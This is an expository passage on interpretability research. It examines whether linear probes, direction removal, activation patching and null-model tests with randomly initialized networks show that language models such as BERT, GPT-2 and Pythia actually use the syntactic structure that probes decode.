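Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the scores for tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. These are still above chance, so training on the task seems to add some irrelevant information as well. They also used an artificial task in which the right answer depended only on the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

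These experiments show that a probe can decode a property that the model doesn't need. They don't suggest that language models ignore grammar, since none of these networks was a transformer, and the simplest just added up word vectors. Language models also have a different task, predicting the next word, and tense and number clearly help with it.

### Three ways to change a state

Here h is a hidden state and v is a vector of length 1 whose direction supposedly encodes a property, such as grammatical number. The dot product v · h measures how far the state extends in that direction.

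- Removal subtracts this component: h′ = h − (v · h)v. For several directions at right angles to one another, the experimenter subtracts each component in turn.
- Replacement takes the component from another sentence. If h_A and h_B are the states of sentences A and B, the new state for B is h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v. Everything else in B's state stays the same.
- Steering adds the direction at a chosen strength α, whatever the state contained before: h′ = h + αv.

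The earlier edits to roles and plural features are variants of these operations. Graichen and colleagues describe a 2024 steering experiment by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who pushed the activations of Spanish inputs in the direction of English ones in the relevant parts of Gemma 2B. This flipped the grammatical number of the verb the model predicted.

An edit can change the output for reasons unrelated to the property, so each method needs a comparison:

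| Method | Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Remove the same number of random directions | Any loss of this many dimensions would do the damage |
| Replacement | Replace the component for an unrelated property, such as tense | Moving any component between sentences would change the verb |
| Steering | Add a random direction at the same strength | Any push of this size would disturb the model |

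Random directions are a fairly weak control. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. A random direction usually accounts for an unremarkable share of that variation, while a direction found by a probe may account for a lot. Removing the probe's direction can then do more damage simply because it changes the state more. For all three methods, a fairer control is to remove directions that encode an unrelated property and account for as much variation.

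### A removal in two dimensions

Suppose the state h is [2, 1] for "dogs" and [1, −2] for "dog". A probe with the direction v = [0.6, 0.8] classifies a noun as plural if v · h is positive. This product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for "dogs" and 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1 for "dog", so the probe classifies both nouns correctly.

Suppose the model's log-odds for "sleep" over "sleeps" equal the second entry of the state. Removing v changes "dogs" to [2, 1] − 2 × [0.6, 0.8] = [0.8, −0.6] and "dog" to [1, −2] + [0.6, 0.8] = [1.6, −1.2]. For the control, we remove the direction [1, 0], which sets the first entry to zero.

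| | Original state | Log-odds | After removing v | Log-odds | After the control | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | [2, 1] | 1 | [0.8, −0.6] | −0.6 | [0, 1] | 1 |
| dog | [1, −2] | −2 | [1.6, −1.2] | −1.2 | [0, −2] | −2 |

Without v, the model prefers "sleeps" after both nouns, and the control changes nothing, so this model uses the direction. If its output depended instead on 0.8 times the first entry minus 0.6 times the second, that value would be 1 for "dogs" and 2 for "dog" with or without v. The probe would be just as accurate, but the model wouldn't use the direction that the probe found.

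The example also shows why removing one direction may not be enough. The new states lie on one line, at 1 and 2 times [0.8, −0.6], so a second probe can still separate them by their distance from zero. Removing that direction too would leave [0, 0] for both words, erasing the number along with everything else in the states.

### Amnesic probing in BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this procedure to BERT-base. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated both steps on what remained until no classifier did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

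In the experiments below, BERT had to predict a hidden word, the task it was trained on. Before any removal, it was right 57.0% of the time on the text for the first three properties and 57.7% on the text for the others.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
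| Detailed part of speech | 78.3 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 84.4 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entities | 90.7 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The clearest positive result is for coarse parts of speech, where removing the information lowered accuracy by 21 points more than the control did. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It dropped from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some of the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

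The result for dependency relations is uninformative. When the word to be predicted was masked, the procedure counted 820 removed directions. BERT's states have only 768 entries, so nothing was left after either targeted or random removal. When BERT could see the word, the procedure removed 738 directions and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, but random removal lowered it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information matters for word prediction, but a five-point difference is weak support for that when so little of the state is left.

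By contrast, probes detect phrase boundaries with about 85% accuracy, but removing them lowers the model's accuracy by about a point or less beyond the control. Across the six properties, with the words visible, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation, but phrase boundaries alone show that a property can be easy to decode and hardly matter to the output at that layer.

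These removals were all from the final layer, which limits what they show. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers and letting the rest of BERT run hurt word prediction more. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and the final layer may just retain them.

A second control tested whether the procedure removed more than the intended property. The researchers gave the correct label back to the model as a short vector and retrained the output step. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, above its original level, which they take as a sign that the removal was selective. But a hidden word's part of speech is a strong clue to the word, so supplying it could raise accuracy above the original level even if the procedure had also destroyed other information.

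### Probe scores and grammar in 32 models

Another approach compares models without changing their states. In 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, Agarwal and colleagues found no overall tendency for those with better probe scores to be better at grammar. One might expect such a tendency if models rely on the trees that probes find. Of the 32 models, 21 generate text, seven are BERT-like, and four are T5 models, which combine a part that processes the input with one that writes the output.

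The researchers trained their probes on news text from the Penn Treebank, with dependency trees from an automatic parser. Besides the structural probe, they used a variant that rotates the states and then stretches each axis, instead of using an arbitrary matrix, and a head-word probe, which predicts which word each word depends on. Their control probe for word meaning predicted the distance between two words' GloVe vectors. For the structural and head-word probes, they used the layer with the best Treebank score. They trained the rotating probe only at the structural probe's best layer.

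The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 13 phenomena. In each pair, only one sentence is acceptable, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

The researchers then fitted a line across the 32 models,

grammar accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error,

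and fitted it again with the control probe's score as a second predictor. In the table, p is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relationship, and adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation between models that the line explains.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p | Adjusted R² | Slope with control added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.109 |
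| Rotation and stretching | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.102 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.048 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose probe finds 10 points more links is on average 1.3 points better at grammar. None of the slopes is statistically significant. In the two isolated correlations mentioned earlier, the structural probe explained about 27% of the variation in performance on words like "themselves", and the control probe explained about 30% on irregular word forms. For subject–verb agreement, where one would most expect a tree to help, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative.

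Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probe and the model sentence by sentence. To choose between "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates", a model should need the link between "prints" and "aggravate". They examined four difficult sets of such pairs, two for agreement and two for questions such as those with "what". In three of the four, for most models, the structural probe's success on the link matched the model's success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time, about as often as two unrelated coin flips would match. Only eight of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly better probe scores on the sentences they judged correctly.

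### Why the correlation might be missing

The obvious reading is that models don't use the trees that probes find. There are several others.

Thirty-two models are too few to measure the slope well. The reported slope and p-value for the structural probe imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a moderately strong one.

The models also include both text generators and BERT-like models. The state of "prints" can contain information about the verb that follows only in the BERT-like models, and the grammar score is computed differently for them because they predict each word with all the others visible. Either difference could obscure a relationship that holds within one kind of model.

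Some of the grammar test doesn't require a tree. Choosing the right irregular form of a verb mostly requires knowing the word. A model could also find the subject correctly and fail because it hasn't learned the plural form of a rare verb. The probes might also measure the wrong thing. They are biased toward links between nearby words, they rely on one annotation scheme, and they come from the layer where the tree is easiest to decode, which may not be the layer where the model uses it.

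Most importantly, a comparison between models can't show what happens inside any of them. Suppose all 32 models rely entirely on their trees, and their probe scores differ only because some states contain more unrelated information that interferes with the probe. The scores would then not correlate with how well the models handle grammar, yet removing the tree from any one model would ruin its grammar. Agarwal and colleagues made no such interventions, and argue that without a correlation there is no reason to investigate causality further. But an intervention can detect a dependence that every model shares, even when there is no correlation.

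Their result still means that nobody should use a syntax probe's score to rank models by their grammar, and they are right to recommend testing behaviour directly instead.

### Spare copies that hide an effect

An intervention can suggest that a model uses a property it doesn't use, or miss one that it does. If removing a property from the activations changes nothing, the model may not use the property, or it may have a second copy of it. Suppose a model's log-odds for a plural verb are the larger of two numbers, each of which is 2 after a plural noun. Setting either number to zero leaves the log-odds at 2, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Setting both to zero lowers the log-odds to 0.

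Similarly, McGrath and colleagues found that some components of real large language models are normally inactive but take over when another component fails (2023, cited in Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). Elazar and colleagues saw a related effect in BERT. With the words visible, they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, and new probes trained on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Their method removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so the later layers could have restored the property from whatever remained.

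Redundancy might also explain an inconsistency that Agarwal and colleagues mention. In 2021, Tucker, Qian and Levy edited a model's internal states to erase what a syntax probe had found. The edits sometimes changed the model's behaviour as expected, but not reliably across models or probes. Poor probes would explain this equally well.

### Patches that wake an unused pathway

A replacement can also change the output through a route that the model normally doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry has no effect on the output. The second would affect it but is always zero, so the network normally copies x through the third entry alone.

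Take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third entry, and replace the component along v in the state for x = 1 with the one from x = 5:

1. The two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their products with v are 1/√2 and 5/√2.
2. The difference is 4/√2. Multiplied by v, it gives (2, 2, 0).
3. The new state is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The edit makes the network behave as though the input had been 5, just as replacing the third entry would. It does this by transferring variation from the first entry, which varies with the input but has no effect, to the second, which has an effect but otherwise never varies. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that v is where the network stores x.

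Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences that name two people and then have one of them give something to the other. After "Mary and John met, and John handed the keys to", for example, the right name is "Mary". They used gradient descent to look for a direction that encodes which name came first, then measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that a replacement removed. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model favours the wrong name.

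| What they replaced | Preference removed (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything inside the small neural network of layer 8 | −8 |
| One direction inside that network | 46.7 |
| The part of this direction that affects the network's output | 13.5 |
| One direction in the hidden state after layer 8 | 140.7 |
| The part of this direction that affects later layers | 127.5 |

Replacing one direction in the small network removes almost half of the preference, even though replacing everything in the network does nothing useful. Most of that effect disappears without the component that can't influence the output on its own, as in the three-entry example. The direction in the hidden state passes the same check, so the method can also find real representations.

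Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that the results it describes are just facts about how networks spread information over many units. Several of them developed the search method that found these directions. They also argue that the check can reject a correct direction. In the three-entry network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1), but the part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, replacing that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

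This depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Replacement normally uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length makes the output 5. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 under this rule, so we can't tell from the small network whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial there because rotating the hidden state can exchange the roles of the two directions. The GPT-2 results are better evidence because the check separates the two directions in that model.

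Wu and colleagues make a stronger point about the size of the effect. The edit inside the small network made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three with this effect would be enough to change the answer. That is reasonable for an ordinary component, but it doesn't explain why replacing the whole small network in layer 8 has no such effect. It would be sensible to distrust a direction if replacing the whole component that contains it changes nothing.

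### Maps that fit any network

In the most general form of replacement, which doesn't need a direction, the experimenter transforms the states with an invertible function φ, swaps some entries of the transformed states between two inputs, and transforms the result back with φ⁻¹. If φ is a rotation, this is the same as replacing components along some directions. To test whether a network follows some algorithm, the experimenter trains φ so that each swap changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

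*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test is uninformative if φ is unrestricted. Under certain assumptions, mainly that different inputs always have different states and that every output is reachable from every layer, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. Much as with powerful probes, the map can do computation that the test attributes to the network. If the state identifies the input, φ can in effect recover the input, and φ⁻¹ can return a state that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

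The proof shows that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia models for the same kind of task with names. The hypothetical algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the first or the second name was repeated. With a flexible φ, the score on held-out data was near 100% in models with random weights, and it was also high in small trained models that can't do the task.

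In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, by contrast, the score for linear maps rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Restricting the test to linear maps therefore made its result depend on what the model had learned, at least here. But the restriction also assumes that the model encodes its variables linearly, and if that is wrong, the test will miss real structure. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

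A high interchange score isn't enough to show that a transformer contains a parser. The score has to be much lower for the same model with random weights, using the same kind of map. Testing the map on a construction missing from its training data would also help, since a map that does the parsing itself may not generalise to that construction.

### How much of the evidence is causal

Researchers have rarely run these tests. In Graichen and colleagues' review of 337 articles published up to July 2025, 19% of the studies intervene on a model and the rest only observe it. The review counts 140 *mechanistic* studies, which examine a model's internal components. Of these, 79% report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, close to the 85% for studies that use probes.

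The 79% doesn't measure how often interventions succeed, because the mechanistic group also includes studies that only observe attention patterns or train probes as a secondary analysis. Graichen and colleagues couldn't calculate a success rate for each method and grammatical phenomenon, because the studies used more than 80 methods, which left groups too small to compare. The percentages also depend on how the researchers in each study judged their own results. Publication bias may be worse for interventions than for probes, since an edit that changes nothing is hard to interpret when the model could be using another copy of the information.

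The coverage is also narrow. About 69% of the articles study only English, and 30% of the individual results concern BERT, a 2018 model. The evidence that models use a structure is therefore strongest for a few well-studied phenomena, such as agreement in number. For most other grammatical structures, researchers have shown that they can decode something but have not yet tested whether the model needs it.

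## What a result must be compared with

Edits to hidden states need a comparison as much as probe scores do. The comparisons described in earlier sections, such as random labels, random dictionaries and random directions, are all null models, cases that lack the claimed structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan of a dead fish, argues that researchers should routinely test claims about the inside of neural networks against null models.

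### A salmon in a scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. For each of 8,064 small blocks of the image, called voxels, they tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods. A voxel passed if p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the photographs had no effect. Sixteen voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

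With 8,064 tests at this threshold, about 8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8 should pass by chance. Getting sixteen isn't very surprising, because false positives come in clumps. Neighbouring voxels share noise, partly because the standard processing blurs the image. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold of 0.25.

### Film reviews in a random BERT

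The neural-network version of this experiment uses a BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing from text. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's hidden states at every layer. They then computed the principal components of these averages, the directions in which they vary most, and correlated each component with the review's sentiment (positive or negative). Some of the correlations were significant at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

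The correlations were individually weak and, according to the paper, would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests. The paper calls this the easy case. The harder cases are those where a score is far above chance but a random network matches it.

### Why a random network contains information

A transformer with random weights still computes its states from the words in the sentence and their positions. Suppose its vectors for "great" and "terrible" are [0.3, −1.1] and [−0.8, 0.4]. A probe with weights [1, −1] gives 1.4 for the first and −1.2 for the second, so it can separate good reviews from bad ones. The network only gave the two words different vectors, and the probe learned from its labels which vector goes with which verdict.

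*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared probes on trained and untrained recurrent networks. With all the labeled data, the probe on an untrained network was only 3 points less accurate than the one on the best trained network at part-of-speech tagging, and 8 points less accurate at supertagging. With 1% of the labels, it was less accurate than the probes on every trained network and a baseline that gives each word its most common tag.

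Zhang and Bowman suggest that, given enough labels, the probe memorises which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tags. Their evidence is that probes could identify a word's neighbours more accurately from untrained networks than from any trained one. Training seems to remove some of this detail. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) describes the same process in transformers, where the training objective determines which information the hidden states lose.

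*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tested two transformers with random weights. Probes on these random models did better than always guessing the most common label but far worse than probes on the trained models. They were no more accurate than probes on the random models' input vectors, so nearly all of their success came from word identity.

Random networks also differ from one another. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 10,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens to untrained models with 1.2 billion parameters. One model predicted the same token after 6.35% of the sequences, and a copy with another random seed predicted a different token after 10.2%. With about 50,000 tokens to choose from, an even spread would give each token 0.002%. Traces of these preferences survive training. A single random network is a poor baseline because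 its particular biases could make a trained model look better or worse than it is.

### Testing against many random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose the analysis and its score, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Run it on the trained model.
3. Make B copies of the network with new random weights and run the same analysis on each, which includes training a new probe every time.
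4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained model, and compute p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1).
5. Report how far the trained model is above the average copy, as well as p.

The formula adds 1 to count the trained model as one more draw. If training made no difference to the score, the trained model would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks. The smallest possible p is therefore 1/21 ≈ 0.048 with 20 copies and 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 with 100.

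Here is an example with invented numbers. A probe predicts whether a noun is singular or plural, both are equally common, and it is right for 84% of 1,000 test words. Chance is 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the score is more than 20 standard errors above chance. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on 20 random copies of the network:

| Accuracy (%) | 78 | 79 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 86 |
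|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The copies average 82%, with a standard deviation of 1.95 points. Four of them score at least 84%, the trained model's score, so p = 5/21 ≈ 0.24. The trained model is 34 points above chance but only 2 points, about one standard deviation, above the copies' average. If it had scored 90%, p would be 1/21 ≈ 0.048, and the gain to report would be 8 points over the copies, not 40 over chance.

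A method can also pass this check by finding nothing in random networks. *Perturbation* (2026) studies how strongly an effect on one item transfers to others in a language model. It compared the transfer patterns of seven random copies of RoBERTa-large, using items with no tokens in common. The patterns agreed no better than chance, and shuffled versions agreed better in 72% of trials.

### What the test did to three probing results

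*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three linear probes, using 100 random copies for each. The first probe predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from trained BERT-base. It performed far above chance at every layer but never significantly better than on the random copies, though the later layers came closer. This doesn't show that BERT's states lack information about sentiment. Averaging a sentence's states preserves rough information about its words, which may be enough to predict sentiment about as well as a linear probe can after so few examples.

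The second probe tagged parts of speech in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier studies, and only those layers were significantly better than the random copies. The gain over the random copies was much smaller than the gain over guessing the most common tag. Parts of speech can still be decoded from the other layers because much of that information is already in the input vectors and survives random layers. Concluding that those layers had worked out the parts of speech would therefore be a false positive.

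The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. This time the copies kept the trained input vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did somewhat better, and in the last layers they beat the copies by about 25 standard deviations. Copies with the same input vectors can differ so little from one another that a small gain spans many standard deviations, so the gain in the score itself should be reported too.

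### Findings that come from testing a lot

Suppose we correlate 50 principal components in each of 12 layers with three labels, say sentiment, tense and number. That makes 12 × 50 × 3 = 1,800 tests. If none of the components is related to any label, about 0.05 × 1,800 = 90 tests will still give p < 0.05. Even with one test per layer, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% if the tests are independent. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

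The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 1,800 ≈ 0.000028. The chance of even one false positive among all 1,800 tests is then at most 5%, whether or not they are independent. However, weak but real effects will often fail to meet this threshold.

The correction also calls for many more random copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that 20 copies are enough for a p below 0.05, but this holds only for a single test. For 12 layers, the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 12 = 1/240, and p can't get that low with fewer than 239 copies. For the 1,800 tests, it would take 35,999. Fewer copies are needed if we record each copy's best score over all layers and compare the trained model's best score with those. This is a single test, and it accounts for the advantage of picking the best layer, because the layer is picked the same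 way for the random copies and the trained model.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, probed 25 models for whether a sentence is grammatical and compared each probe with probes trained on shuffled labels. They counted a probe as a success only if it beat the shuffled-label probes by at least 5 points and the difference was significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction. This correction is slightly less strict than the one described above.

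They used a control to help choose this margin. In "these dogs like to jump" and "these dogs likes to jump", the state at "dogs" can't contain information about the error, because the models attend only to earlier words. Probes at such points scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the shuffled labels, so a 5-point gain is well outside that range. The margin matters because each comparison used 100 runs on largely the same sentences, and with enough runs even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant.

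### Which null for which claim

A null model can only exclude the explanation that it reproduces. These are the main choices:

| Null model | False belief it can exclude | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | That the result reflects training, when the architecture and the words are enough | Help from trained input vectors alone |
| Random layers above trained input vectors | That the layers learned something, when the input vectors are enough | Layers that learned word associations instead of syntax |
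| Shuffled labels | That the probe found a regularity, when it can fit any labels this well | Regularities of the wrong kind, such as word identity |
| Random subspace of the same size | That a subspace is special, when any other would do | A subspace that matters for an unrelated reason |
| Shuffled word order | That the result depends on order, when word counts are enough | Nearness and fixed phrases, which depend on order but aren't trees |
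| Partly trained checkpoints | That a structure comes with an ability, when it was there long before | A shared cause behind both |

Comparisons with text whose words have been shuffled need particular care, because such text is unlike the training data. A lower score on shuffled text may mean that the model processes it badly, not that the original result depended on grammar.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) used a stricter form of shuffling when it probed 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M for word categories from WordNet. It shuffled labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length, vector size and type, so a category of mostly long, rare words couldn't pass just because such words are easy to recognise.

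*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends another null, randomly rotating the hidden states, because it takes little compute. This null is useful for testing claims about single entries of a state, such as a "plural neuron", because a rotation mixes the entries together. It can't test an ordinary linear probe, though, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same predictions.

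*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) tests for semantic roles by comparing trained layers with random ones. The models had to find the words in a sentence that answer questions like "Who took a walk?". They were scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. In the largest of the four models, which has 57 million parameters above the input vectors, frozen trained layers scored 44.7 and frozen random layers 26.1. Training every layer on the task gave 65.8. The frozen trained layers therefore achieved (44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) ≈ 47% of the improvement over random layers that training every layer achieved.

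The input vectors were trainable in all three conditions, so the 18.6-point gain must come from the layers. The gain is good evidence that ordinary language-model training teaches something useful for finding roles. It is weaker evidence that the layers represent roles, because it could also come from the layers learning that the answer to "who" is usually a person.

### Scores on shuffled and corrupted features

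Sometimes the data needs a null more than the network does. In one common test, researchers predict human descriptions of a concept, such as "has fur", from a model's vector for the word. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, repeated it with input vectors from BERT and then spoiled the descriptions in several ways. One of their datasets describes 541 concepts with 2,526 features:

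| Features to predict | Score (F1) | Score when predicting the features from themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled among concepts | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | not reported |

The last column gives the ceiling for each score, which is low because the method compresses the features into a few dimensions. Shuffled features scored 0.10, well below the 0.25 for real ones, although Abdelhalim and colleagues write that they scored nearly as well. But the shuffled features reach 77% of their ceiling and the real ones 93%, so part of the score comes from how sparse the table of features is.

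Replacing each concept's category with a random one, so that a dog might be a kind of furniture, lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. But if categories are only a small share of the 2,526 features, the overall score would barely change even if the vectors predicted real categories perfectly and random ones not at all. Scoring the categories separately would be more informative. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025), the study that this work builds on, also found 0.25 for real features and 0.01 for random numbers, and argues that beating random numbers is not enough to show shared knowledge. The shuffled features support that conclusion better than the corrupted categories do.

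### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides failures into four types, which need different remedies:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the seed or the data, or arises by chance from many tests. The remedies are repetition, corrections and error bars.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. A linear probe can't detect agreement between two entries of a state, for example, however much data it gets.
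- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher measures whether a property is decodable but claims that the network computes it.

The random BERT has the first and last of these problems. Null models detect many cases of both, but they don't help with non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem.

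The paper's smallest example is a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To find out which units explain the output, a researcher switches the others off by setting them to 0:

1. If only A remains, the output equals X.
2. If only B remains, the output equals X.
3. If both remain, the output equals X.

All three explanations fit perfectly, and the random copies of a larger network would not help choose among them. Preferring the simplest explanation wouldn't help either, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple, and swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged. The correct conclusion is that either unit is enough.

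A researcher can settle the question with a different experiment, setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which rules out "B alone" because that explanation predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both units. The right experiment is obvious in this network, but in a large one, where spare copies may become active only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

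Probes and sparse features have a related problem, which the paper calls *underspecification*. Two dictionaries with different features can reconstruct the same states about equally well, and a state can fit trees drawn under more than one annotation scheme. Researchers can address this by restricting the kinds of explanation they allow, for example by limiting a probe's capacity, but the restriction is an assumption, not a finding. Even if a network implements one true algorithm, researchers still need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

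### Evidence from training

Studying how a structure develops can provide more evidence. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most work on the inside of models describes a finished network, often a single one, and doesn't explain why training produced it. They cite several findings about syntax. Saphra and Lopez showed in 2019 that representations of syntax emerge before those of meaning. Chen and others found in 2024 that internal syntactic structure leads models to learn grammatical rules. Qin and others, also in 2024, trained models on texts of varying syntactic complexity and found that the mix of data determines whether a model learns hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts.

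Comparing checkpoints from training, or models trained on different data, can separate explanations that fit the finished model equally well. Suppose a model chooses the right verb in "a mouse by the cats moves", and a probe finds the correct tree. If the model could already choose the right verb at a checkpoint where the probe recovered the tree no better than it did from copies with random weights, the model must have used another method then. If the tree became decodable first, the model may depend on it, but both could also follow from something else the model learned earlier. Varying the training data gives stronger evidence because the experimenter controls the cause.

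Biderman and colleagues also warn that findings can depend on the random seed or on small differences in training data. Randomly initialized copies don't address this, because they show how untrained networks vary. A claim about transformers in general should be tested on several trained models.

### Is a random network too easy to beat?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such artifacts "a low bar". Nearly any trained network differs from a random one in ways that help a probe. For example, a model that just adds up trained word vectors doesn't encode which word has which role. But its vector for "people" will be close to those of other typical subjects, so a probe for the subject will probably do better with these vectors than with random ones.

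This weak test is still worth running, because the sentiment probe on BERT failed it. It also takes little compute, since testing a probe on an existing model doesn't require retraining the model, and some nulls reuse the saved states. But a researcher who claims more than "training made a difference" also has to rule out the strongest rival explanation. For a syntax probe, that is usually word meaning or closeness, which a random network can't learn. The researcher then has to build the comparison into the sentences, for instance by using each noun in both roles or by placing a second noun next to the verb.
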